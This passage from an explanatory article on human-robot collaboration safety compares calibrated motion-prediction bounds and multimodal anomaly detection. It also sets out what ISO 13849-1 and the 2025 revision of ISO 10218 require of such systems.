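| Constant speed of 2 m/s | 0.69 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 1.6 × 10^−7 |
| Separate calibration for each joint and time | 0.09 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 9.5 × 10^−7 |
| One calibration for the whole prediction | 0.41 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 1.9 × 10^−8 |

The separate calibration gives a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the constant-speed model. But each prediction contains 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at each of ten time points. Even if each sphere fails only 0.01% of the time, as many as 1.3% of predictions could contain a failure. The last row uses a stricter calibration, under which 99.99% of predictions should contain no failure. It gives the lowest bound but occasionally blocks off a very large space. The researchers didn't measure how much work the robot completed with each method, so the volumes are only an indirect guide to productivity.

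Tracking joints doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The capsules enclose body parts, so they may not include a ladder on someone's shoulder. Thumm and colleagues also assume that only one person is present. If someone slumps against a wall, the shield can keep the robot from hitting them but can't make it fetch help.

A co-robot could therefore use position-based protection to prevent collisions and a novelty detector to decide when to ask or call someone. Missing the 40 clips in the earlier example would then be much less likely to cause a collision, although the robot might still fail to help. The developer could also choose a threshold that gives fewer false alarms without making collisions more likely.

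### Adding the robot's own sensors

The robot itself causes some unexpected events. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction*, Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues (2026) filmed people handing a cup to a robot, which placed it on another object, picked it up again and handed it back. Six people each did this 12 times. The 72 recordings included 17 failures, such as a dropped cup, a collision or an extra person entering the scene.

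The MADRI detector takes 768 features from a video network for each clip of about two seconds. It can also use the forces in the robot's joints, the gripper's position, and a scene graph, which lists the people and objects in view and the relations between them. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns from normal recordings, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something unusual is happening.

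Adding data from the robot's sensors to the video improved detection. When the robot reached the limit of its joints, the sensor data made the prolonged strain much clearer than video alone. It also reduced brief false peaks in other recordings. Adding the scene graph to the video made detection worse. Ribeiro and colleagues think this was because the software that produced the graphs performed poorly and the failures didn't involve unusual relations between people and objects.

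The result supports using robot sensors to detect robot faults. It provides little evidence that they can detect novel human activities, since a person squatting a meter away doesn't change the force in the robot's joints. Those sensors would help more if the person were pulling on the cup or leaning on the arm.

The researchers' choice of thresholds also makes the results too optimistic for continuous use. They scaled the errors in each video from 0 to 1, then used the correct labels to find the threshold with the best F1 score. A running robot has no correct labels, and it can't compute the largest error in a recording that hasn't ended. The scaling would also give the clip with the largest error in every video a score of 1, even if nothing had gone wrong. Setting a fixed threshold from separate normal recordings would be a fairer test.

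### What the safety standards require

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, covers functions such as stopping a machine when someone enters a danger zone. It divides these functions into five performance levels, based on how often they fail dangerously (ISO, 2023). A dangerous failure is one that stops a safety function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work (BSI, 2023). Level d, a common target for robots that work near people, allows between 10^−7 and 10^−6 dangerous failures per hour.

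Thumm and colleagues' bound of 9.5 × 10^−7 falls just inside that range, but certification also depends on the standard's requirements for the system's architecture, for detecting faults and for preventing design errors. Their bound counts only prediction errors, so failures of the cameras, computer or brakes would add to the failure rate.

According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the standard's software chapter has no specific requirements for AI. Designers must, however, specify each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for restarting. An unfamiliar activity is much harder to define as a trigger than a person crossing a line, and a smoothing rule that needs six seconds would have to fit within the permitted response time.

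Industrial robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218, which changed substantially in 2025. The previous version required every safety function to meet level d and use a category 3 architecture, which generally keeps working after a single fault. The new version sets default levels for individual functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop, and designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

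The new version of ISO 10218 also makes it easier to use a system without redundant hardware. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, describes one option as a failure rate below 4.43 × 10^−7 per hour. A committee member confirms that figure in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. Thumm and colleagues' system has no redundant hardware, and the main bound on its failure rate is more than twice this limit. When the system uses one calibration for the whole prediction, the bound is well below the limit, but it doesn't include hardware failures.

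The committee member also argues that in complex technology, systematic failures are a greater concern than random hardware faults. A recognizer that labels squats "falling" has a systematic failure. It may make the same mistake every time someone squats, even if all the hardware works, and a second identical recognizer would make it too.

Part 2 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete robot applications. It does not use the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, with its tools, workpieces and tasks, can be tested and approved as collaborative. It covers three methods, none of which requires the robot to identify the person's activity: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and distance, and limiting the force of any contact.

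In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of standards that manufacturers can use to show compliance with the EU's Machinery Directive. That list expires on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive. The United States has adopted the 2025 texts as the national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. It excludes health care, household products and service robots that the public can approach. It therefore does not cover a robot that follows an older person around the house and helps after a fall, even though an unrecognized activity could matter more there than in a factory.
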